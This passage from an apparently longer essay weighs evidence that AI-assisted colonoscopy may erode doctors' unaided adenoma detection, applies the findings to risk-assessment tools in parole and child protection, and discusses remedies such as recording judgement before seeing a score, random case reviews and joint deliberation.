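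Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

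The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may explain the fall in detection. The later group of patients included more men, but this is unlikely to be the reason, because adenomas were more common in men. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the researchers allowed for differences such as age and sex. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. According to the HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection.

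A study by Okumura and colleagues, also from 2025, found no such decline. They followed doctors for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the AI arrived got better at working without it. Those with lower rates neither improved significantly nor got worse. The study covered only one centre, and some of the system's developers were on the research team.

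Loss of skill is therefore possible but not inevitable. Three months may be too short to show whether doctors adapt, and doctors at a single centre may have unusually good habits. One possible explanation for a loss comes from an earlier study, in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was marking it for them.

These results may not transfer to parole or child protection. A colonoscopist looks for adenomas that are already there, while a parole board has to predict something that may happen years later. Practitioners are not very good at such long-term predictions, so they have little skill to lose. Their skills of direct observation, such as noticing that a patient is becoming agitated or that a child is afraid of a parent, are more like a colonoscopist's.

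### Would it matter if practitioners lost the skill?

If a tool is better than practitioners and always available, it may seem pointless to preserve their ability to work without it, because the time they spend practising without it could go to something the tool cannot do. Wallace accepts part of this argument. He thinks doctors should give up some of their traditional authority where medicine has reliable rules for diagnosis and treatment, and he mentions that nurse practitioners already do some work that doctors used to do.

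A rough calculation shows how much depends on the tool being available. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about a fifth. Suppose it raises a doctor's rate from 28.4 to 34.4 per cent, but lowers the same doctor's unaided rate to 22.4, as in Poland. If the AI is available for a share *a* of examinations, the doctor's average rate is:

34.4*a* + 22.4(1 − *a*)

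This is higher than the original 28.4 only when *a* is more than one half. A clinic with the AI in every room would find more adenomas despite the loss of skill, but one that had it only two days a week would find fewer. The figures come from different studies, and the advantage of AI in the trials could be too large if the doctors in the comparison groups had also lost some skill.

Risk assessment tools are not always available. In the child protection service that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a technical problem made the tool's score unavailable in afternoon meetings. New South Wales stopped using Structured Decision Making after about 14 years, so some of its caseworkers may never have done the job without it. A service that expects to drop or replace its tool needs staff who can assess risk without it.

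Practitioners need some skills even when the tool always works, such as observing a child or noticing that a result makes no sense. Developing new tools also requires people who understand the work because, as Wallace says, experienced practitioners often have the insights that later become rules. The argument for letting practitioners lose skills is therefore strong for long-term forecasting but weak for observation.

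### Remedies for individual practitioners

A practitioner can protect her judgement by recording it before she sees the score. Wallace describes an experiment in which experienced judges read about a shoplifting case and then rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence. Those who rolled a nine were likely to choose eight months, and those who rolled a three were more likely to choose five. If a meaningless number can affect a judge that much, a risk score might easily affect what a caseworker thinks she saw.

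But an independent forecast is not necessarily a better one. In the Australian study, psychiatric nurses predicted aggression more accurately after completing a checklist than without it. Helen should therefore first record what she observes, such as a bruise or a child's silence, and leave the forecast to the tool. If she also writes down her own prediction, the service can later use it to check her judgement, without changing the score.

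Some experimental evidence supports requiring practitioners to justify their decisions. In a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, participants in a flight simulator had to account for their strategies and results. Cummings reports that this reduced both kinds of automation error and improved overall performance. The effect could be smaller in an office where managers want staff to agree with the tool. If Helen has to give reasons only when she disagrees with the tool, agreeing will be easier. A service could also ask for reasons in some of the cases where she agrees.

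Wallace suggests random case reviews for real services as well as for users of the SARAT. Inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, whereas a random sample would include ordinary and good decisions. Staff could discuss these without having to decide anything that day. Wallace reports no trial of such reviews. A service could start one by giving staff old cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many errors they noticed. This would also let staff practise without putting a current client at risk.

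Hospitals can give feedback on outcomes more easily than parole offices, where outcomes may take years to become known. Zhou's hospital tells doctors their detection rates and how long their examinations take, and helps those with low rates improve. Feedback may also help people predict reoffending, since the untrained people who matched COMPAS received it after every case.

Snow proposed some simpler measures in *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on Supporting Families, a British government blog, such as teaching staff about a tool's limits and asking a colleague to argue the opposite case. Her later interview study did not test these measures, but it gives some reason to doubt that training is enough, because practitioners who had received the same training in the same tool differed greatly in how well they understood it.

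### Deciding together

Wallace's main remedy is joint deliberation, which he bases on Aristotle's idea of *politikê*. Aristotle used *phronēsis* for the practical wisdom of an exceptionally good person, who can see what a situation requires and do it. *Politikê* is practical wisdom exercised by a community. Its members need not be exceptional, because each may notice something the others miss. They also use laws and tools to achieve what they could not through good character alone.

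Wallace wants colleagues to check a tool's assessments together and to support each other in carrying out the decision. Two caseworkers who might each be too afraid to confront a hostile family alone may have enough courage to do it together. A practitioner who thinks a procedure is wrong should seek colleagues' support before challenging it, since a group is harder to dismiss.

He illustrates the idea with a neonatal intensive care unit in the Netherlands, which had to decide whether to continue treating babies who might die anyway. The treating doctor had usually decided, often without asking the nurses. Staff disagreed about treatment, and some felt angry, guilty or powerless. The unit then began meeting every two weeks with an outside facilitator, who encouraged everyone involved in a baby's care to speak. When there was no current case, staff practised on fictitious ones. Doctors became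 more likely to keep to an agreed decision, and nurses found it easier to explain decisions to parents.

These benefits are real, but they do not show that joint deliberation prevents moral buffering by a risk tool, because staff in the unit used set methods for discussing ethical problems and did not follow a score. Wallace gives no figures on whether the babies did better.

Working in groups can also weaken responsibility. Cummings cites research on "social loafing", in which people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, and suggests having as few people as possible make a decision with a computer. In a large meeting, Helen could blame her colleagues as well as the tool. The Minnesota committee's results also showed that groups do not necessarily predict better.

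The Dutch unit avoided part of this problem because the treating doctor still made the final decision. Doctors who disagreed with the team for personal reasons had to hand the patient to someone else. A child protection service could similarly let the group question Helen's assessment while she, or another named person, made the decision and signed the reasons for it. Anyone who disagreed could also record that.
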